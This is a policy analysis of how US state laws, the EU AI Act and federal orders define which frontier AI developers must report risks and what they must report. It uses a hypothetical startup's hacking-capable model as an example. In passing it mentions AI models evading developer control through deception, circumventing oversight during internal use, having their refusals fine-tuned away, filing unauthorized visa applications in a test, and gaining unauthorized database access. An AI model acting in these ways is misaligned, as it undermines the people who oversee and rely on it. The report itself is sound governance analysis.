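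Even so, a lawyer could have argued that the order did not cover ESM3. The lower limit applied to models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, but ESM3 also learned from the three-dimensional structures of proteins and descriptions of their functions. To meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, a model also had to be useful "across a wide range of contexts," which is doubtful for one that works only on proteins.

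The lower limit would have applied to much smaller organizations. A hundred H100s at 40% utilization perform 10²³ operations in about a month, and many universities could afford that.

None of the later laws has a similar limit. ESM3 was trained with about 1% of the compute that would make it a frontier model in California, New York or Illinois, and it doesn't meet the EU guidelines' criterion of generating language, images or video. Someone who trained a similar model today would probably not have to report under any of these laws, even though all three state laws count help with biological weapons as a catastrophic risk.

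### The case for compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the most careful case for basing reporting duties on training compute. They argue that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and therefore tend to pose greater risks. Developers can estimate compute before training, and outsiders can check the estimate. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares small companies. The threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer that uses less compute to stay below it will usually end up with a weaker model.

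Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as a rough first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. They recommend that regulators then rely on better evidence, such as tests of what a model can do, and they advise against using compute alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. A rough filter suits a reporting duty because if it catches a harmless model, the developer only has to fill out some forms. Under a licensing system, the same mistake could delay a useful product.

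SB 53's criteria for judging a definition closely match these arguments. If possible, a developer should be able to tell whether it qualifies before it starts to train or deploy a model. The test should be simple, and people outside the company should be able to verify the answer. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson similarly said of the EU guidelines that companies should find it fairly easy to assess whether the rules cover their models.

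Outsiders can't easily verify whether a company has trained a model above the computing threshold. A large data center is difficult to hide, and its power supply indicates roughly how many chips it holds, so outsiders can establish that a company could have trained such a model. But they can't easily see how the company divides the chips' time between training new models and running old ones for customers, so they need its records to find out whether it trained one.

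### What compute misses

Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. She gives examples of small models that outperform much larger ones from only a year or so earlier. Llama 3 8B, for instance, beats Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. Better data and training methods can make up for using much less compute.

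In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At eight months, a result that took 10²⁶ operations in late 2023 would take about 4.4 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the EU's systemic-risk threshold. At 14 months, it would still take 1.7 × 10²⁵. The study measured how well models predict text, so it doesn't show that the compute needed for dangerous abilities falls at the same rate, but it would be surprising if that compute didn't fall at all.

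DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3% of the compute in the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It then built R1 on top of V3, and R1's published results in mathematics and programming were close to those of OpenAI's best released model at the time. A law based only on that threshold would not have covered either model.

Distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or text it has written to train a smaller one with similar abilities, widens the gap. In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned several small open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1, and reported that one with 32 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks. New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to JD Supra. Legislators dropped that provision from the final version when they aligned the law with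 California's.

That omission matters more when different companies make the two models. If one company makes both, the larger model may already bring that company under the law. But a copy made by another company may have most of the original's abilities and none of its safeguards, and its developer may have used too little compute to have to report.

None of the legal thresholds in the table counts the computation a model uses when it answers. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have built models that work through a problem at length before answering, and these tend to do better when given more time. A user with a large budget can therefore get better results from the same weights. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that a shift in spending from training to use could undermine governance based on training compute.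 Computation at use would be hard to add to the thresholds, since a developer cannot know in advance how much its customers will buy.

Fixed thresholds can also end up covering too many models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks large models, had identified more than 30 above 10²⁵ operations by June 2025. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed that threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. The American threshold would then cover more models than the EU's did in mid-2025.

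Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. In their median forecast, it would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Hooker favors moving thresholds too. Such thresholds would keep the workload manageable, but a developer could not be sure whether it was covered without knowing how much compute its competitors had used, which they often keep secret. A moving threshold would also release some models from scrutiny because others had become larger, even if the released models could still help someone make a pathogen.

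Both kinds of error are therefore growing, as dangerous abilities become available in models below the threshold and more ordinary products rise above it. Raising the threshold would reduce paperwork but miss more small, capable models, and lowering it would do the opposite, so no single threshold solves both problems.

### Triggers based on the company

New York's original RAISE Act defined large developers as companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models, according to JD Supra. Most individual models also had to exceed both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute costs to qualify, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final law instead uses California's revenue test for developers, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California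 Law* explains.

Revenue is easier to establish than the cost of a training run, because companies already calculate it for tax authorities and investors. Counting affiliates' revenue also prevents a large company from avoiding the test by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. But revenue is a poor guide to what a company is building. Anthropic's revenue in 2023 was well below $500 million, so it would not have counted as a large developer in 2024 if SB 53 had applied then, although it was already building some of the most capable models. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist and two partners, raised billions of dollars before it had anything to sell. If a company like that trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, it would have to report critical safety incidents but would not owe the periodic risk summaries. A test that companies could meet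 through either revenue or spending would close this gap.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan go further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), arguing that the main trigger should be a characteristic of the company, such as its spending on AI research and development, rather than of any one model. One reason they give is that risks can arise from a company's work as a whole, including its security and its use of unreleased models. The visa applications that Anthropic's model filed during testing fit this argument, since they resulted from how the company ran a test. A company trigger would also still apply if techniques changed, so it would cover a developer that moved its spending from training to reinforcement learning or to computation when the model is used.

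A spending test would need its own limits, however. A carmaker could spend a billion dollars on driving software without building anything like a general-purpose model. Officials would also have to decide which salaries and data centers count as AI research, and companies would have an incentive to classify them as something else. Because the duty would apply to the company as a whole, officials would still need another way to choose which of its models to examine.

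### Triggers based on what a model can do

A reporting trigger based on a model's capabilities would come closest to measuring what officials want to know. The 2023 order already defined dual-use foundation models by their capabilities, although in practice it relied on compute.

In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, though its provider can argue that it exceptionally does not. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Under Annex XIII of the AI Act, the Commission must consider criteria that include benchmark results and the model's reach, with a presumption of high market impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU. It could use this power to designate a model such as DeepSeek's R1. The Commission has broad leeway to decide whether a model matches "the most advanced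 models," according to Technology's Legal Edge, and a developer can't calculate the answer in advance. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 uses a classified benchmark of cyber capability to select models for voluntary review.

Tests also have weaknesses as triggers. As with red-teaming, a reassuring result may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough, and later users may find capabilities the testers missed. Developers can train a model to do well or badly on a known test. If a high score brings new duties, a company also has a reason not to test thoroughly. A law could address this by requiring specific tests and letting outsiders run them, but it would then need another trigger to decide which developers must test.

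That is a good reason to combine the methods, much as Heim and Koessler suggest. Compute would determine which developers must test their models and file basic reports, and the test results would determine which of them must report more. A power like the Commission's to designate other models would cover capable models that fall below the compute threshold. The state laws have a compute threshold but no such power, so a California official who learned of a dangerous model trained with 10²⁵ operations could not bring it under SB 53.

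The thresholds are also harder to change in the states than in Europe. The AI Act allows the Commission to amend the 10²⁵ figure through a delegated act, without a new law. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but only the legislature can change them. SB 53 states that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary. New York's office will publish its first recommendations in 2028 and Illinois's agency in 2029. If California changes its definitions before the other two states do, the three will no longer share a definition of which developers must report.

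## How significant risk is defined and where it is left vague

Rules that require reports about dangerous AI define the danger in different ways. Biden's 2023 order described what a dangerous model can do. California, New York and Illinois set thresholds for casualties and damage and list the causes that count. The European Union compares a model with the most advanced models of its time. A model can therefore meet the definition in Biden's order but not the one the states use. Several key terms in these definitions also have no settled meaning.

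### The 2023 order's dual-use foundation model

The order's definition, as printed in the Federal Register, starts with four conditions that have little to do with danger. The model must be trained on broad data and apply to a wide range of contexts. It must "generally" use self-supervision, which is training in which the right answers come from the data itself, as when a model predicts the next word of a text, and it must contain "at least tens of billions of parameters." A model with 8 billion parameters would therefore not qualify, however dangerous it was, and whether one with 15 billion would qualify is open to argument.

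To meet the condition about danger, a model must perform at a high level on tasks that pose a "serious risk" to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety. The order gives no number of deaths, sum of money or probability that would make a risk serious. It also doesn't specify whether a "high level" means better than an amateur, better than an expert or better than existing software.

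The order gives three examples. The first is making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The order gives no baseline for "substantially," though non-experts can already learn a good deal from a search engine and a library. The second is enabling "powerful offensive cyber operations" by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets. The third is evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation," so a model that openly ignored an instruction to stop would not quite match it. The order introduces the list with "such as by," so other dangers could count too. For example, a model that could crash a stock exchange might qualify as a risk to national economic security.

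A model also met the definition if it "could be easily modified" to perform these tasks. This covers a model that has a dangerous skill but refuses to use it, because anyone with the weights can often remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning. The order states separately that technical safeguards do not exempt a model from the definition. "Easily modified" may also cover a model that lacks the skill but could learn it quickly.

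How easy a change is depends on who is making it. Fine-tuning that costs a few hundred dollars is easy for almost anyone, but a foreign intelligence service could also manage a $5 million project. If a developer keeps its weights private, outsiders can only use whatever fine-tuning service it offers, unless they steal the weights. The order does not say whether to take theft into account.

Officials could run the reporting program without answering any of these questions because the interim rule relied on training compute instead. A company had to report a model above the compute threshold even if it was harmless, but did not have to report a smaller model that had designed a new nerve agent in a test.

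### Catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois

SB 53, in AGORA's copy of the text, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

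- providing expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evading the control of its developer or user

California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves both harm on the scale the statute sets and one of the causes it lists. If a model gave expert help with a poison that could foreseeably injure only 20 people and do little damage to property, the risk would not be catastrophic. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an explainer by a think tank, lists the casualty figures and the causes side by side, as if any one of them were enough.

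SB 53 also excludes the risk from information a model provides if the same information is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. Availability through a competitor's chatbot therefore does not qualify. The law also excludes risk from lawful activity of the federal government. It excludes harm from a model working together with other software, unless the model materially contributed to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

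The condition about human oversight leaves out an important kind of attack, in which a person directs the model. Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital chain's computers, choosing each target and approving each step, and more than 50 patients die. The model had meaningful human supervision, because the criminal was supervising it. It also gave no help with a listed weapon, and it did what its user wanted. Prosecutors might argue that a model tricked into ignoring its safeguards is "evading the control" of its developer, but that reading is strained if the model did nothing to escape. Read literally, the definition probably does not count the risk of this attack as catastrophic, though it probably would if the criminal had given one instruction and left the model to work unsupervised.

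The $1 billion threshold is hard to apply to cyberattacks. The NotPetya malware of 2017 spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world and did an estimated $10 billion in damage, much of it from idle factories and ports. SB 53 counts "damage to, or loss of, property," including intangible property. A court would have to decide whether a week of lost sales qualifies, and whether malware that hits thousands of companies over several days is a single incident. If the attack on each company counted as a separate incident, few attacks would reach the threshold.

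"Foreseeable" and "material" are even harder to interpret. In ordinary negligence law, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated it. That reading would suit SB 53, because a developer could not make a danger unforeseeable by declining to test for it. "Material" might mean likely, or it might mean important even if unlikely. For uncertain events such as a possible merger, American securities law considers both how likely the event is and how large its effect would be. If a California court borrowed that approach, a 1% chance of a thousand deaths would very likely be material. A developer that read "material" as "more likely than not" would leave the same risk out of its reports.

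New York's original law was stricter about causation. It required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, as the Future of Privacy Forum describes it, whereas a foreseeable harm can be improbable. The governor signed an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment replaced the old definition of harm with California's definition of catastrophic risk. The amended text, in the bill printed by the New York State Senate (2026), repeats California's figures, causes and exclusions almost word for word. So does the Illinois General Assembly's act, whose definition Davis Wright Tremaine calls "virtually identical" to the other two. Courts in the three states could still interpret "material" differently,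 because no state's courts have to follow another's rulings on it.

### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk without casualty or damage figures. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because a model reaches so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole." The harm must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain," meaning through the companies that build products on the model and the customers who use them.

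This definition includes harms that the American states leave out. If thousands of employers used hiring software built on one model, and the model rated applicants from one ethnic group too low, the damage to fundamental rights could be systemic. The same damage would not be a catastrophic risk under California law, because it involves no single incident, no mass casualties and none of the listed causes.

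High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the ones recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard is therefore relative and rises as the best models improve. *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act justifies this on the grounds that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities." A relative standard is sensible for dangers that nobody has seen before, since they will probably appear first in the leading models, but it is less suitable for a fixed danger. A model skilled enough to help someone make a pathogen doesn't become safer when a competitor releases a better model.

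Compute creates only a presumption that a model has these capabilities. Suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, can also show that it does. The Commission may also designate a model itself, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of scientific experts.

The Commission must use the criteria in Annex XIII to make that decision. According to the EU AI Act, these include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output the model handles, and the benchmark results and market reach described earlier. They also include training compute, which estimated cost, time or energy use can help indicate. The annex does not specify how much weight each criterion carries, and none of them is an estimate of how much harm the model could do.

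The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, adds some detail to the Act's general wording. It names four risks that companies signing its safety chapter must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first three closely resemble the examples in Biden's order.

### Who decides what the words mean

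Under state law, the developer is the first to decide what counts as a significant risk. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but it lets the developer choose those thresholds. One company could set its cyber threshold at a model that finds any unknown flaw in widely used software, while another could wait until a model takes over a well-defended corporate network by itself. An official comparing their reports would be comparing risks judged by different standards.

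A developer that misreads the definition has some protection. All three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that honestly and reasonably took "single incident" to mean an attack on a single victim could probably rely on this exception.

California's agencies can do little to settle what "catastrophic risk" means. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general make rules about the definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but the final version instead has the Department of Technology make yearly recommendations to the legislature. Catastrophic risk isn't among the definitions the department must review. The department could presumably raise a problem anyway, but no official has a duty to check whether the figures and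 causes in the definition still make sense.

New York's new AI office has more power because it can adopt regulations to implement the law "as needed." It could, for example, publish a rule on when a series of attacks counts as one incident. A further bill in the New York State Senate would require the office to set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks by July 1, 2028, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk." That would shift much of the judgment from companies to officials, who would first have to decide what "unreasonable" means. The version of the Illinois bill that went forward from its first chamber, published by the Illinois General Assembly, grants no comparable general power to make rules.

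State courts have final say over what the laws' vague terms mean, but they may not rule for years. In all three states, the attorney general decides whether to sue a developer over a missing report or a false statement about risk. California also lets employees who work on catastrophic risks sue if their company punishes them for a protected warning about one. A judge there might therefore first have to interpret "material" in a dispute between a developer and its staff. California judges must interpret the act "liberally" to carry out its purposes, which favors a broad reading of unclear words.

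In Europe, the provider makes the first assessment and the Commission can overrule it. The provider can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts. Under Biden's order, the Commerce Department would have settled most questions by setting the technical conditions for reporting.

### One model under every definition

Suppose Plover, a startup in San Francisco, trains a general-purpose model with 200 billion parameters on about 33 trillion tokens. By the formula in the previous section, that takes about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Plover intended to build an assistant for office work, but its testers discover that the model is unusually good at finding unknown flaws in server software and writing programs that exploit them. Plover has never trained a larger model.

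| Definition | Does the model meet it? | Does Plover have to report? |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use foundation model (2023 US order, revoked) | Almost certainly | No |
| Catastrophic risk (California, New York, Illinois) | No | No |
| Systemic risk (EU) | Presumed to | Yes, if Plover offers the model in the EU |
| Covered frontier model (Executive Order 14409) | Depends on a classified benchmark | No, taking part is voluntary |

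Plover's model fits the 2023 order's definition well. It is broadly trained, has plenty of parameters, and has an unexpected skill close to the order's second example. It would still fit the definition if Plover added a filter that blocks requests for attacks. But Plover used only two-fifths of the compute threshold in the interim rule, so it would not have had to tell Commerce what its testers found. The department could have lowered the threshold or added a test of cyber skill, but the rule BIS proposed in 2024 did neither.

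The state laws lead to the same practical result for a different reason. All three define catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, and Plover's model falls below the compute threshold for one. Even if Plover's engineers concluded that the model would probably shut down a national power grid, that would not be a catastrophic risk under these laws.

Plover has used four times the amount of compute that creates a presumption of systemic risk in the EU, so it would have to notify the Commission if it put the model on the European market. This duty depends on the compute and would apply even if the model couldn't find any flaws. Plover could argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but its test results would make that argument hard to win.

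If Plover had used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, its model would be a frontier model in all three states. The risk would then count as catastrophic if the model could foreseeably carry out a large enough attack without meaningful human supervision. To avoid that conclusion, a company could say that its model only assists human hackers. Officials checking this claim would need to know how much of the work the testers had done themselves.

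If Plover had used 8 × 10²⁴ operations instead, the European presumption would not apply either. The Commission could still designate the model, but it is unclear whether excelling in one field is enough. A model might match the leaders at hacking, the one ability that worries officials, but be mediocre at mathematics, law and medicine.

If Plover had also trained a much larger model, it would be a frontier developer, and California's whistleblower protections would cover warnings about the smaller, dangerous model. That part of SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include risks from any foundation model, regardless of the compute used to train it. An employee responsible for assessing such risks could warn the attorney general about the smaller model, and Plover could not lawfully punish the employee if they had reasonable cause to believe the danger was specific and substantial. Plover would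 still have no duty to assess or report that model's risks. The Illinois bill also protects whistleblowers, but it uses the ordinary definition of catastrophic risk, which is limited to frontier models, so a warning about such risk from the smaller model would not qualify.

If Plover had built a tool that could only find and exploit software flaws, it would probably meet none of the first three definitions, whatever its size, because each applies only to models with general uses. The federal benchmark in the table measures cyber capability directly, so it is the most relevant of the four tests to what Plover's testers found.

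### Should the terms be vague?

The case for open wording is that nobody can list the dangers of a technology that is still changing. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which regulating too early may lock in bad policy and waiting too long may leave people exposed. The report presents SB 53 as a way out, because companies design their own methods of managing risk and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. A detailed statutory list of dangerous capabilities would work against this approach, because it would reflect only what was known when legislators wrote it, and companies would tend to test for what was on it.

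Events since SB 53 passed support this view. Ziosi and colleagues point out that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to databases, risks that were hypothetical a year earlier. A broad phrase such as "serious risk to security" covers these cases without amendment.

A company has to decide what to report before any official or judge has clarified the terms that define significant risk. A cautious company may report every remote possibility, which takes time and makes the important reports harder for officials to find. A less cautious company may interpret every doubtful term in its own favor, so it does less work and appears safer. Vague terms can therefore put honest companies at a disadvantage.

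Vague terms also give officials discretion they may misuse. "National economic security" is broad enough to justify questions about almost any successful product, and an administration could pursue a company it dislikes while ignoring the same conduct by a friendly one. American courts can refuse to enforce a law too vague for people to know what it requires, although they are more lenient with rules for businesses than with criminal laws. The good-faith exception in the state laws reduces the danger for companies that make an honest mistake in a statement.

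In all three states, a developer can work out from its compute whether it is covered, so the vagueness of "foreseeable" and "material" does not leave small companies unsure whether the law applies to them. These words affect what a covered company must assess and disclose, and a company that reads them too cautiously will write a longer report. The objection to vagueness would be much stronger if the same words decided whether a company could release a model, because a mistake could then cost it months of sales.

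Plover's case also suggests that exact terms are not necessarily safer than vague ones. The vague definition in the 2023 order covered its model, but an exact compute threshold excused Plover from reporting, both under the order and in the states. SB 53 describes the cause of harm most carefully in its clause on cyberattacks without human supervision, but that clause probably leaves out the attacks that criminals are most likely to attempt first.

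But a broad definition is useful only if someone is responsible for applying it. Nobody was under the 2023 order, because the compute threshold had taken the definition's place. A better arrangement would keep the broad words in the statute and have an agency publish worked examples, revising them as models change. The agency could specify, for instance, whether an attack on forty hospitals over three days is one incident, and how much a human must do before supervision is "meaningful." The examples would give companies firmer guidance and make it harder for officials to treat similar cases differently. New York's office already has the power to do this by regulation. In California, Cal OES could offer informal advice, but SB 53 gives it no general power to make its interpretation binding.

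## What current laws require developers to report before and after release

Most reports under these laws are routine, required even when nothing has gone wrong. The European Union is the only one of these governments that requires developers to give notice of a particular model before they finish training it. California, New York and Illinois require almost no information about a model until the developer starts using it internally. Developers publish most of what these states require at release on their own websites, where officials and the public can read it.

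### The two-week notice in Europe

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission "without delay," and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold of 10²⁵ operations or the provider learns that it will. In its guidelines, the Commission expects providers to estimate a model's compute before the main training run, so the notice for a very large model should usually arrive before that run or soon after it starts.

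The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, mainly an estimate of compute, but it does not have to describe any danger.

A provider can attach arguments that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it has to support them with evidence about the model itself. Benchmark scores far below those of the leading models would be useful evidence, but good safeguards probably would not, because the classification depends on what the model can do. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model keeps its classification. When the Commission has designated a model on its own initiative, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

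This exception will probably matter more each year, because the Act's standard rises as the leading models improve. A company whose model barely passes the threshold today may have an ordinary model and a reasonable case for exemption, but it must still send the notice and argue for the exemption.

### Technical documentation and the Code of Practice

Providers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation, even for models far below the systemic-risk threshold, though some open-source models below that threshold are exempt. Annex XI of the Act lists the contents, which include the model's architecture, its number of parameters, where its training data came from, and how much computation and energy the training used. For a systemic-risk model, the provider must add its evaluation methods and results and describe any red-teaming. Providers must send this documentation to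 the authorities only if the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, or a national authority asks for it. They must also publish a summary of the content used for training.

The EU's 2025 Code of Practice turns the Act's general duties into specific documents with deadlines. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a safety and security framework, which explains how they assess systemic risks and decide whether those risks are acceptable. They give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting it. The framework must also include an estimate of when the company will build a model in a higher risk tier than any it has built so far, which gives officials some advance warning.

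A signatory must also give the AI Office a model report for each systemic-risk model by the time it puts the model on the market. The report must describe the model and how the company tested it, include any reports from outside evaluators, and explain why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that conclusion would no longer hold. If the company has a good reason for being late, it can send a shorter interim report and take up to 15 more business days for the full one. It generally has to update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

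Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still assess and reduce systemic risks under the Act, but it has to show the Commission its compliance in some other way. The AI Office may then have to request information that a signatory would have sent automatically.

### Frameworks and transparency reports in California

California relies much more on publication. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), which reproduces SB 53's section on routine disclosures, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects. These include how the company sets its danger thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights from theft, and manages the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes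 a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

Because a company has to comply with its own framework, a specific promise creates more legal risk than a general one, which gives companies a reason to write vaguely. "We will delay release if a model passes test X" is easy to enforce, whereas "we will consider appropriate measures" is nearly impossible to break. New York's equivalent, in New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), covers the same ten subjects but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle them. California's law does not include that phrase, and Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks as one of the design choices the state faces as it begins to implement the law.

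In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet this duty. It kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy separate and voluntary. Anyone who wants to know whether a particular safety promise is binding in California therefore has to check which document contains it.

SB 53 also requires a transparency report whenever a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. All frontier developers have to publish the basic report, which gives:

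- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date, languages and types of output
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use

Only large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and any other steps they took to follow their framework. A developer with $400 million in annual revenue does not count as large, so it could release a model that it knew to be good at designing pathogens and leave that out of its report. The law forbids the developer from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk but may not require it to address the risk.

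A company can meet this duty with a system card, a document that many developers already publish to describe a new model and its tests. One such card led to a dispute in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model's cyber capability as high, and the group argued that this required protections against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI denied breaking the law and read its framework as requiring those protections only if a model could also work independently for long periods. The allegation does not establish a violation, but outsiders could compare OpenAI's conduct with its promise only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the system card.

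The developer can publish its transparency report when it releases the model, so officials get no time to react beforehand. The report also doesn't have to show that the model is safe. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care."

The developer also has some control over when it owes a new report. Its framework must explain how it decides that a model is "substantially modified," but SB 53 sets no threshold. Suppose a company slightly improves a model's hacking ability every two weeks. If it judges each update separately, none may be substantial, even though the model after a year is very different from the one in the last report.

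### Confidential summaries of internal use

Developers often use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it, for example to write software or help train the next model. During that time the model may have access to the company's code and computers. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send Cal OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use. The summary is due every three months, unless the company chooses another "reasonable schedule" and informs Cal OES in writing.

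New York will require the same kind of summary from January 2027, but the state's AI office, DIGIT, must first agree to any other schedule, according to New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026). California's law would let a company propose one summary a year and leave Cal OES to argue that this was unreasonable. Under New York's current guidance, summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

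*AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, a report on the New York law by the local radio station WRFA, describes these filings as quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks. But the statute requires developers to submit only a summary of the assessment, and the summary covers only risks from internal use.

The word "any" also lets a company report very little, because it has nothing to summarize for a quarter in which it assessed nothing. Its framework must explain how it assesses internal risks, so it can't ignore the subject altogether, but the framework could provide for one assessment a year. The laws do not specify what a summary must contain or how long it should be, so either a page of conclusions or a detailed account of tests would comply.

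No summary filed with Cal OES appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell which kind the state is getting. In New York, DIGIT must let only authorized staff see the summaries, though it can share them with other government bodies. The New York law also contains what looks like a drafting mistake. It exempts reports on internal use "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one" from public-records requests, but section 1421 covers the documents that companies publish, and the duty to file the reports is in section 1422. The legislature almost certainly meant to exempt the confidential summaries, but a lawyer seeking one under the records law might try to use the error.

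### Registration in New York

New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). To register, a large frontier developer files a disclosure statement listing the names it does business under, the addresses of its headquarters and New York offices, and three people the state can contact, as required by New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026).

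The developer must also disclose its owners. If it is privately held, it must name everyone who has a stake of at least 5% or had one in the past five years. If its shares trade publicly, it must name only owners with at least 50%, and many large listed companies have no such owner. A company that goes public may therefore tell the state much less about its owners than before.

The statutory list doesn't include any information about models. From registration alone, New York will learn who owns a developer and whom to call, but not how many frontier models the developer has or whether it plans to train another. The law lets DIGIT prescribe the form of the statement and says that the statement must contain "all the information required by the office." DIGIT could try to use that clause to ask about current and planned models, though a developer might object that the legislature had already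 specified what belongs in the statement.

Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes ownership. They also pay a share of the program's running costs. DIGIT will publish the names of the companies that have filed.

This duty comes closer to licensing than anything else in the New York law, because a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has a current statement on file and has made its payment. But it works more like business registration than drug approval. The section gives DIGIT no grounds for refusing a complete statement, and the developer does not have to prove that its models are safe.

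New York's definitions, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, make it hard to tell when a newcomer must register. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model, intending to use enough compute to make it a frontier model. But a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company partway through training its first large model could therefore argue that, although it is a frontier developer, it isn't yet developing a frontier model under the registration rule. Registering before training starts is safer, since the statement is short and the argument might fail.

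### Which Illinois duties begin in 2027

Illinois will require a similar disclosure statement from January 1, 2027, but developers must renew it every year instead of every two years. They file it with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The duties to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor begin a year later.

Lawyers' summaries differ on when the transparency reports are first required. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists a delayed start only for the framework and the audits, which suggests that transparency reports and confidential summaries of internal use begin in 2027 with the rest of the act. One sentence in Davis Wright Tremaine's alert could be read to mean that transparency reports begin on January 1, 2028, but the alert's opening summary also lists a delay only for the framework and the audits. A 2027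 start for the transparency reports seems more likely.

Under that reading, a large developer releasing a model in 2027 would have to summarize the risk assessments it made under its framework, even though Illinois would not yet require it to have a framework. This should matter little in practice, because California already requires the same company to have one. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, which would make it easier for researchers to compare many reports.

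### South Korea's AI Basic Act

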